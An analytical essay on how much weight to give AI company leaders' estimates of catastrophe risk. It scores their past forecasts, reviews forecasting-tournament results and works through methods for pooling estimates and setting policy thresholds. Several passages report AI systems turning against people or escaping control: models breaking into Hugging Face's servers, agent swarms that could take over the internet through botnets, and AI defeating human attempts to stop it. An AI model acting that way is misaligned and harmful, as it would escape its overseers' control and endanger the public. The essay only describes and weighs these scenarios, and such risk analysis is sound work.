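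The first charge fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. He says the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei had written in his September essay that such self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

Anthropic had already answered a similar accusation from Coxon. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities. The day after the statement appeared, Amodei described the pull between safety and progress as one of the "central tensions" at the company.

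The statement is evidence about Anthropic's conduct, or at least its reputation, but not about the size of the risk. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, has a p(doom) above 80 per cent, while Verdon wants AI sooner. They could both sign because people can object to a company's double standards however worried they are about AI. Many critics go further and argue that Amodei would stop building AI if he really believed there was a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

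Three hypothetical leaders have each estimated the chance of catastrophe if their company keeps building AI and the chance if it stops while its rivals continue.

| Leader | If the company builds | If it leaves | Main reason for building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 25% | 27% | To lower the risk |
| Emil | 5% | 5% | To gain the benefits of AI |
| Fay | 25% | 24% | To get rich |

Dora thinks her company is more careful than the ones that would replace it. If the catastrophe is extinction, lowering its probability by two percentage points saves an expected 160 million lives, so she would feel obliged to continue. Emil sees no harm in continuing. Fay thinks she is making things slightly worse but continues anyway. Because all three keep working, an observer can't tell from that which of these views each of them holds.

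Dora's decision depends on the difference between her two figures, not on how high they are, so she would also continue if they were 85 and 87 per cent. The critics' argument therefore holds only if the world would be safer if the company left. If Dora thought that leaving would cut the risk from 25 to 15 per cent, her staying would be strong evidence against either her sincerity or her character.

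The same reasoning explains how a leader can build quickly and call for a slowdown in the same week. If Dora thinks a halt by every company would cut the chance of catastrophe to 5 per cent, she should want them all to stop but refuse to stop alone. Amodei's conduct in September fits this reasoning, but it would also fit a leader who wanted to hold back competitors.

There are good reasons to distrust Dora's estimate. It is flattering, and it supports the course that will make her a billionaire. Hendrycks described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Dora may also have left out her own effect on the race. If rivals speed up because her company exists, the true figure for leaving might be 23 per cent instead of 27. And almost no leader gives estimates precise enough to show a two-point gap, since someone who rounds to the nearest 5 would call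 both figures 25. This last objection isn't decisive, because people can be surer of a difference than of either figure, just as a driver can be sure that a seat belt helps without knowing the chance of a crash.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner deciding for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. The result reverses only if there is no limit to how much better extra wealth can make people's lives.

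A simplified calculation shows why the limit matters. Suppose life without advanced AI is worth 1, extinction 0, and a world of AI-created abundance 1.2. Building AI is worthwhile only if the chance of survival times 1.2 is more than 1, so the planner should refuse at any risk above about 17 per cent. If abundance is worth 2, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A leader who expects AI to cure most diseases and end poverty might sincerely believe the risk is 25 per cent and still think AI is worth building, although the people who would share the risk have not agreed to it.

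So a leader who keeps building may believe the risk is 25 per cent, believe it is 5 per cent, or not care about the question. Stopping would be far more informative. If Amodei closed a company that investors value at $1.75 trillion, hardly anyone would doubt that he meant what he said. But very few people would do that, even if they were sincere. Suppose that 1 in 50 leaders who believed the risk was 25 per cent would close their company, and that no other leader would. A listener who sees a leader carry on should then multiply the odds that the leader believes in a 25 per cent risk by 0.98.

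## Can the leaders' calibration be tested on their other forecasts?

Listeners can at least try to judge the heads of AI companies as they would a weather forecaster, by comparing past forecasts with what happened. These leaders have made many predictions about AI, and some of the deadlines have passed.

### What a single outcome can show

The catastrophe estimates themselves will never provide much of a test. Suppose Gus puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 5 per cent, Hana puts it at 25, and 2036 arrives without one. Gus gave this outcome a probability of 0.95 and Hana gave it 0.75, so it favours Gus by a factor of 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. After ten years of waiting, a listener who had thought them equally likely to be right would lean towards Gus by only 56 to 44.

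A catastrophe would favour Hana's estimate over Gus's by five to one, but if it killed everyone, nobody could score the forecasts. People would therefore only ever see results that count against her. The Brier score for a year without catastrophe is 0.0025 for Gus, 0.0625 for Hana and a perfect zero for someone who said that the danger was impossible. Amodei's 25 per cent has no deadline, so it can't be tested even in this limited way.

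Testing calibration properly requires many questions. Suppose a forecaster says 10 per cent on 40 unrelated questions. About four of the events should happen if the forecaster is right, and about ten if the true rate is 25 per cent. If a listener rejects the forecaster's figure when eight or more happen, the listener will wrongly reject a well-calibrated forecaster about 4 per cent of the time and catch one whose true rate is 25 per cent about 82 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want the first figure below 5 per cent and the second above 80 per cent, which takes about 40 questions here. Telling a true rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent to the same standard would take roughly 800 questions.

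The questions also have to be independent. If a person makes forty predictions that all depend on how fast language models improve, one mistake about that speed could make most of them wrong.

### Forecasts with a deadline

The table lists dated forecasts by five leaders and how they stood in early December 2026.

| Date | Leader | Forecast | Deadline | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
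| 2011 | Legg | Human-level AI | 2018; 2028; 2050 | 10%; 50%; 90% | Not by 2018, otherwise open |
| Apr 2019 | Musk | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | "For sure" | Wrong |
| Aug 2023 | Amodei | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Aug 2026 | "Could" | Right |
| Mar 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Wrong |
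| Jan 2025 | Hassabis | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | None | Wrong |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | Sept 2025 | "I think" | Wrong, though true at Anthropic a year later |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei | Anthropic's models reach its third safety level | End of 2025 | "May" | Right, in effect |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei | AI as intelligent as Nobel prizewinners in many fields | Mar 2029 | "70 or 80 percent" | Open |
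| Apr 2025 | Hassabis | Artificial general intelligence | 2035 | None | Open |
| June 2025 | Altman | AI that can "figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | "Likely" | Right |
| Oct 2025 | Altman | An "automated AI research intern" at OpenAI | Sept 2026 | None | Arguably right |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | "Powerful AI" | Jan 2028 | "May" | Open |
| Sept 2026 | Amodei | AI agents capable of taking over the internet | Sept 2027 | "Could" | Open |

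Eight of the thirteen forecasts have come due, not counting Legg's date of 2018, and the leaders were right about four of them. None of the eight came with a numerical probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. If "may", "probably" and similar words all meant even odds, the leaders were perfectly calibrated as a group. If they meant 80 per cent, the leaders were probably overconfident, since well-calibrated forecasters would get four or fewer right only about 6 per cent of the time. In either case, eight forecasts are far short of the 40 needed.

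Legg is the only leader who gave a full set of probabilities for when human-level AI would arrive. He gave them in the same 2011 interview in which he put the chance of extinction at 5 to 50 per cent. He thought human-level AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, and it did not arrive. He gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and his even-odds date was still 2028 in 2023. If it arrives by then, the probability he gave will have been five times that of someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance in 2011. That would be an impressive forecast, but it would not be evidence of whether his extinction figure was right.

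Musk's two failed predictions were both too early. Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020, and when it began a small service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. At the end of 2025, AI systems could recall more facts than any human, but people could still carry out much longer projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's best public model in early 2026 could manage software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. A listener should therefore expect things to happen later than Musk predicts. That would be a reason to lower his 20 per cent if it were a forecast for the next few years, but he hasn't given a deadline, and a delay doesn't necessarily make the danger smaller.

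Hassabis missed his date for starting clinical trials by at least a year. In January 2026 he said his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, expected to start them by the end of that year. His window for artificial general intelligence, five to ten years from April 2025, is later than Amodei's and easier to meet because it is wider.

Altman's "research intern" was a goal, and he said that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach it. Nobody agreed in advance what such an intern should be able to do. By November 2026 AI systems were producing hundreds of new mathematical results, which no intern could do, but proving theorems isn't the same as carrying out an assigned project in a laboratory. Anthropic's description of its model Claude is a closer match. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's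 research and development in August 2026, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. So something like Altman's intern existed by his deadline, at least at a rival company.

Unlike weather forecasters, leaders can also influence the outcomes they predict. Anthropic assigns its models to safety levels, and a model at level three could let an unskilled person do dangerous biological work that now takes someone with a doctorate in virology. Amodei said in March 2025 that the company might reach that level within the year. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level-three safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Amodei had in effect predicted a decision by his own company.

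### Ninety per cent of the code

Outsiders have examined Amodei's forecast about code more closely than any other. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant.

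If he meant everyone's code, he was badly wrong. After the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code, but only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that went into use.

His forecast was closer if he meant only code at Anthropic. Before the company launched its coding tool in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about half in October 2025, based on public remarks and private conversations with staff. Anthropic itself reported over 80 per cent for May 2026. Its amended share filing gave over 90 per cent for September 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). The company therefore probably reached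 90 per cent between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, rather than in the three to six months he predicted.

Still, Amodei was right that a very large change was coming, though he expected it too soon. In March 2025, a forecast of no change would have put the September figure at about 5 per cent. The actual figure was roughly 50, so that forecast would have missed by 45 points, and Amodei's 90 per cent missed by 40. By May 2026 the forecast of no change would have been at least 75 points too low, while Amodei's was within 10 points of the actual figure.

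A post from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, also tried to score the forecast. Amodei gave no probability, so the post's writer took his range of three to six months to imply a 65 per cent chance of success within six months, and so a 35 per cent chance of failure. The writer had expected failure and estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, meaning that he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. The writer's own revised estimate was that reaching 90 per cent would take 9 to 15 months. Anthropic's figures put the date at the end of that range or later, so his estimate may also have been slightly too optimistic.

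Amodei's later defence of the prediction is more troubling than the miss itself. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong but that within Anthropic it was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 per cent of all the company's code, Amodei said this was the case on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the "absolutely true" remark. Redwood concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his offhand statements, even about simple facts, and contrasted them with the precise claims in Anthropic's technical documents, which more people check before publication.

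This matters for p(doom) because Amodei's 25 per cent was also a spoken answer to an interviewer. If he could be loose about a quantity that his own staff could count, listeners have no reason to expect him to be more careful about a probability that nobody can measure. But the Redwood post also says that people often misreport him. He said that AI might write "essentially all" code, and many people repeated this as a firm prediction.

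### Warnings that are hard to refute

The deadline for Amodei's warning about the internet has not yet passed. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he worried a more capable swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" in 6 to 12 months. The swarm would use a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

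Security specialists disagreed about how plausible this was. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that ordinary botnets cost their owners little to run, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs a lot of computing power, which somebody could cut off. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel thought swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

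Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Whether the forecast can be proved wrong depends on the answer. If the internet is working normally in September 2027, Amodei might still be right, because he wrote only that a swarm could be *capable* of taking it over, and a capable swarm might exist but never try. He was also writing to persuade companies to take precautions. If they do and nothing happens, he can reasonably say that the warning worked. A p(doom) is hard to test for the same reason, because a leader who helps to prevent a catastrophe will look like one who exaggerated the danger.

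A forecast that AI agents would control ten million devices for a week before 12 September 2027, without human direction, would be much easier to judge. Unlike his warning, Amodei's March 2025 forecast about Nobel-level intelligence has both a latest date and a probability. He said that such models would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years" and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". If we read that as 75 per cent by March 2029, his Brier score will be 0.0625 if the models arrive by then and 0.5625 if they don't. His view that powerful AI "may" arrive within one to two years, which Fortune reported in January 2026, can't be scored because it has no probability.

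### Which forecasts people remember

The table includes only forecasts that somebody thought worth remembering, so they aren't a random sample. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) is a rare case where a commentator admits how he chose one. He had set a calendar reminder to revisit Amodei's code forecast a year later, "suspecting it would make for a laugh". When he did, he concluded that Amodei hadn't been exactly right but had mainly oversimplified.

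The verdict on Amodei's forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code depended heavily on when people checked it and whose code they counted. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code himself for more than two months. People could cite Cherny as proof that Amodei was right, or the industry average as proof that he was wrong.

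Suppose a leader makes 50 forecasts and 35 come true. If critics remember 60 per cent of the misses, because they are funny, and 10 per cent of the hits, their list will contain nine misses and three or four hits. The leader will seem to be wrong more than 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent. The leader's own list will be biased the other way. According to Dwarkesh Patel's transcript of their interview, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as he expected over the previous three years, "plus or minus a year or two". He conceded that he might not have predicted how strongly the progress would favour coding. His account may be fair, but he is marking his own forecasts, and an error of a year or two is large when many of them look only one to four years ahead.

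Avoiding both biases requires choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers. No AI leader has done this in public for a sustained period, but researchers have done it with other people.

### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament on existential risk also included questions about the near future. In 2025 the organisers checked 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by then. The subjects included AI, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate technology.

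Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what AI actually achieved, as set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
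| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four tests aren't independent, because all the results can be explained by language models improving faster than most people expected. The experts did better on AI, but they were surprised too. If the results amount to one test, they favour the experts by roughly between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the tests were independent, a listener could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1.

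On the climate questions, by contrast, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may tend to expect fast progress in it, which would make their forecasts look better for AI than for hydrogen. AI leaders have spent their careers on a technology that did advance fast, so we can't tell from their good forecasts whether they have good judgement or are just optimistic.

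Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who would have ranked below about 97 per cent of participants. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage, since many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, though not enough to beat the trend rule.

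The organisers wanted to know whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run. They divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. So if Amodei and LeCun had both taken part and one had done much better on the short-run questions, a listener would have learned almost nothing about which of them to believe about extinction.

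There could still be a correlation, because thirty-eight questions over three years measure anyone's skill only roughly, and a rough measure makes a real correlation look weaker than it is. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

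The lack of a correlation is a practical problem for anyone who needs a number now. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts of engineered pandemics to ask whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm. The experts' figures implied a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of his model, the experts' figures made faster science a bad idea for anyone who valued the future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future had to be worth vastly more than that before faster science became a bad idea. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters, but the short-run results that came out a year later gave no reason to prefer either group.

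### What leaders know and what they don't

AI leaders have an advantage over outsiders because they see models months before the public does, as well as failed experiments, unpublished safety tests and plans for the next round of training. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Outsiders couldn't check this at the time. Two months later, METR checked it using Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which supported his claim.

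Some figures companies have since published show how much outsiders had been missing. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, 金融界 puts the figure per engineer at over 45 times, although the two measures may not match exactly and both count lines of code, not their value. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considered a drastic acceleration "imminent". According to Huamani, Anthropic has argued that companies should do everything possible to narrow the gap between what they know and what the public knows. Until they do, a leader's statement that AI is about to speed up deserves more weight than the same statement from a professor.

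This inside knowledge is limited even where it is strongest. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers don't truly know what their models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". Staff can test a model beforehand, but they can't prove it will never behave in a particular way.

Judging the danger also takes more than knowing how fast AI is improving. In his January 2026 essay Amodei described powerful AI as a "country" of geniuses in a data centre and wrote that it would have a good chance of taking over the world "if for some reason it chose to do so". He has better information than nearly anyone about when such a country might exist. But nobody has built these systems yet, and his unpublished test results on today's models help predict whether future models would choose to take over only to the extent that the two are alike. Whether people would stop them depends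 on governments, armies, rival companies and the public, and diplomats and intelligence officers probably know more about most of these than he does.

Amodei seems to agree that the outcome depends on more than the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers and societies can change the size of the risk, and can make it very small with the right choices. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, his 25 per cent must be partly a forecast of how well other people will behave.

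People can disagree about how fast AI will progress and still give similar estimates of the danger. The Redwood post argued that Amodei's forecasts of AI progress were too aggressive. Its author gave even odds that AI would fully automate research engineering at the leading company by around the start of 2032, a timeline several years slower than Amodei's. Yet he put the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20 per cent, which is close to Amodei's number, although the two estimates may cover different events.

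People with technical expertise have made this kind of mistake before. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist and recruited scientists for the British government during the war, called it a "certainty" that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. The arms race continued, but nobody used a nuclear bomb in war. Snow was right that more countries would get the bomb, but he misjudged what they would do with it. Lists of failed forecasts tend to include memorable misses like his. Others who feared nuclear war in 1960 may have estimated the risk soundly and been lucky that no war happened.

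A hypothetical calculation shows how much a leader's inside knowledge could change an outsider's estimate. Suppose a catastrophe by 2036 requires AI to become powerful enough to cause one, to turn against people, and to defeat their attempts to stop it. An outsider gives these steps probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 per cent, each assuming the steps before it, which makes 6 per cent overall. A leader with an excellent record of forecasting AI progress then says that powerful AI is 95 per cent likely by 2036. If the outsider believes this, the overall figure rises to 11.4 per cent. Knowledge of capabilities alone can't raise it above 12 per cent, which is the figure if powerful AI is certain. To reach 25 per cent, the outsider would also have to raise the combined probability of the other two steps from 12 to about 26 per cent, and the leader's record on the speed of AI progress is no reason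 to do that.

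## How should forecasters and policymakers use the numbers?

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give such figures no weight. They compare them to a claim that there is an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without asking for the evidence. They think people who give figures for AI catastrophe have no good evidence.

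An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and two sensible comparison groups might give estimates 20 per cent apart. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI developers and governments will behave.

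Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecaster's record can't help either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better forecaster from their Brier scores with 95 per cent confidence.

The trillion is misleading because it assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, with only about 1,000 of them on events with a true probability below 1 per cent. Large exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1 per cent were right, the chance of that would be only 5 per cent. Narayanan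 and Kapoor are right, though, that even a superb record on elections wouldn't show that a person can forecast an AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to people's long-run estimates.

They also make a political argument, which is the part of their case they have developed most since. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and a stranger's hunch is not such a reason. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that the effects of AI policies are as uncertain as the risk, and that sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if those companies' safeguards failed. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary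 Government Intervention?*, their 2026 essay for the institute, sets a higher bar for measures that act before any harm has occurred, burden people who didn't cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They would rather spend on resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids.

The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10 per cent in September 2026, then published another essay on AI safety that didn't address the number. The essay recommended several layers of defence in case training an AI system to have the right goals fails.

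### Why refusing to estimate isn't neutral

A government that rejects an expensive safety measure is acting as though the risk is below some level, and if officials don't state that level, nobody can check it. Friedman (2019) argues in *War and Chance*, a book about uncertainty in foreign policy, that judgements of probability are sometimes logically necessary for sound choices.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Nearly everyone can agree on cheap measures with other benefits, such as protecting whistleblowers. But if a measure is costly and its only benefit is to prevent an AI catastrophe, they would have to reject it, just as they would if they put the risk at zero. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The same reader points out that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and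 Kapoor's own claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

They answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reason to demand stronger evidence for a ban than for a research grant, but people who might die in a catastrophe haven't consented to the risk either. In another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus defends probabilities as a way to hold forecasters to account and as a complement to tools such as scenario planning. Accountability works well for forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but badly for forecasts of extinction.

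A minister shouldn't adopt Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent, or anybody else's, but may still learn something from hearing it.

### From a statement to a new probability

A forecaster can update on a leader's statement as the listener did on the snow forecasts. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 5 per cent chance of a defined catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 19, or about 7 per cent. With a ratio of 3, they become 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent.

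A forecaster might use a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when a chief executive who was worried long before the company existed gives a round figure on stage, with no time frame. For example, the forecaster might think there was a 45 per cent chance of hearing such an estimate if a catastrophe was coming and a 30 per cent chance if it wasn't.

For a ratio of 3, a leader would have to say something that is hard to explain unless the danger is real. Suppose the head of a company with a billion customers has said 5 per cent for years, then publishes a figure of 25 per cent for extinction by 2036, cites test results that outside evaluators have checked, and withdraws a profitable product. Statements and actions like these might have a 6 per cent chance if a catastrophe was coming and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. All these ratios are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often leaders make such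 statements before a catastrophe.

Forecasters can easily choose ratios that are too high. In the invented example at the start, a statement was twice as likely if advanced AI was very dangerous as if it was fairly safe. But even very dangerous AI had only a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the ratio for catastrophe was about 1.55. For that ratio to reach 3, the statement would have to be about seven times as likely in the dangerous case.

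Forecasters should also update only on new information. Someone who took account of Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent in 2023 should change their own forecast little on hearing him say 25 per cent in 2025. The direction of the change depends on what the forecaster expected from that speaker. If Dan Hendrycks, whose figure is above 80 per cent, announced 25 per cent, most listeners should become less worried.

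### Five leaders are not five witnesses

Suppose five leaders each make a statement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the statements were independent, the forecaster could multiply the ratios to get about 7.6, which would raise the probability from 5 per cent to 29 per cent. But the leaders read the same research, hire from the same circles and know one another's figures. If one of them is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same direction.

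Statisticians handle this by asking how many independent estimates would be as accurate as the average of several correlated ones. For *n* estimates with equal errors and a correlation of *r* between each pair, the answer is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five speakers with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent speakers. The combined ratio is then roughly 1.5 to the power of 1.5, or 1.8, so the forecaster should move from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent, instead of the 29 per cent that five independent speakers would justify. The 0.6 is a guess. At 0.3 the five would count as 2.3 speakers, and at 0.9 as 1.1.

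Adding more speakers of the same kind hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of them would provide no more information than 1.7 independent ones. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg describes an "information cascade", in which people see so many others endorse a belief that they reasonably copy the group instead of relying on their own judgement. Anyone who signed the letter for that reason added no evidence. A forecaster would learn more from one informed person outside these circles, such as an insurer or a former sceptic, than from another hundred signatures.

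### Averaging in log odds

Forecasters who want to combine several people's estimates into one figure often take the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds. If three people say 1, 10 and 50 per cent, their odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of the product is about 0.104, which is a probability of 9.4 per cent. The simple average of the three probabilities is 20.3 per cent.

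Log odds suit this purpose because evidence multiplies odds, so equally strong pieces of evidence move the log odds by equal amounts. In log odds, the change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is about as large as the change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, while either change barely affects a simple average.

One extremely low answer can dominate a log-odds average. If four leaders say 25 per cent and a fifth says one in a million, the log-odds average is 2.6 per cent and the simple average is 20. Which is better depends on why they disagree. If all five are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, the log-odds average makes more sense. If only one of them has the right picture of the world and nobody can tell which, the simple average is correct, because there is a four in five chance that the risk is 25 per cent. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in such estimates,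 defends log odds as a default but concedes that there is a reasonable case for simple means. A policymaker should probably ask for both averages.

Forecasting teams sometimes push the pooled figure towards 0 or 100 per cent. This makes sense when each person knows something the others don't. Suppose three people all start at 5 per cent, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each then estimates 14 per cent, so the average is also 14, but someone with all three pieces should estimate 59. If the three had read the same document instead, 14 per cent would already be right, and pushing it to 59 would count the document three times.

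It isn't obvious whether to adjust a pooled estimate from AI leaders up or down. The usual method multiplies the log odds, which lowers any figure below 50 per cent. Doubling them turns a pooled 25 per cent into 10. But if the leaders started at 5 per cent and evidence raised them to 25, doubling the effect of that evidence gives 68. Since the leaders share so much of their information, a forecaster should make neither adjustment. Asking each of them for an independent impression, like the one Hinton gave METR, would reduce the double counting before any averaging.

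### When the exact probability doesn't matter

A policymaker often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the point at which a decision changes. Suppose a safety measure costs $1,000 per resident and would cut the risk of human extinction over the next 20 years by a tenth, from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, for example. The government values a life at $10 million, so it will spend $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death.

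If the risk is *p*, the measure lowers each resident's chance of dying by 0.1 × *p*, which is worth 0.1 × *p* × $10 million. This equals $1,000 when *p* is 0.1 per cent. The government should therefore adopt the measure at any probability from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

The table compares three prices and three of the figures already discussed. It treats all three figures as estimates of the probability of extinction over the same 20 years, which makes them look more comparable than they are.

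| Cost per resident | Break-even risk | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) | Amodei (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| $10,000 | 1% | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| $100,000 | 10% | Reject | Reject | Adopt |

Officials don't need to settle p(doom) to make a decision at the lowest price. At the highest, the decision depends on whether p(doom) is 3 or 25 per cent, so officials should be least willing to rely on a number from an interview in that case. The college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million would justify paying about three cents.

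The calculation counts only people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction is treated as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any measure, as in Pascal's wager. Leaving out future generations avoids this problem, and the cheapest measure is still easily justified.

The assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth matters as much as the probability does. If there is a one in three chance that the measure backfires and raises the risk by a tenth instead, the expected reduction falls to a thirtieth and every break-even figure triples. The $100,000 measure then requires a risk of 30 per cent, which is above Amodei's estimate of 25. If backfiring is as likely as success, the expected reduction is zero and no p(doom) can justify the measure. A measure whose other benefits, such as protecting power stations from ordinary hackers, exceed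 its cost is worth adopting even at a p(doom) of zero.

The probability in the formula is also the risk *without* the measure, which leaders rarely give. Another reader of the 2024 essay contrasts AI with asteroids, where an astronomer can calculate the danger if nobody acts and then work out what a deflection mission would change. AI has no such natural baseline, because people create the danger and companies already have commercial reasons to try to make their products controllable. An official can still specify a baseline, such as current laws and current company practice, so the reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here seems too strong. But an official who puts a leader's overall figure into the formula may be using an estimate that already includes the expected effect of government action.

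### What numbers do to officials' decisions

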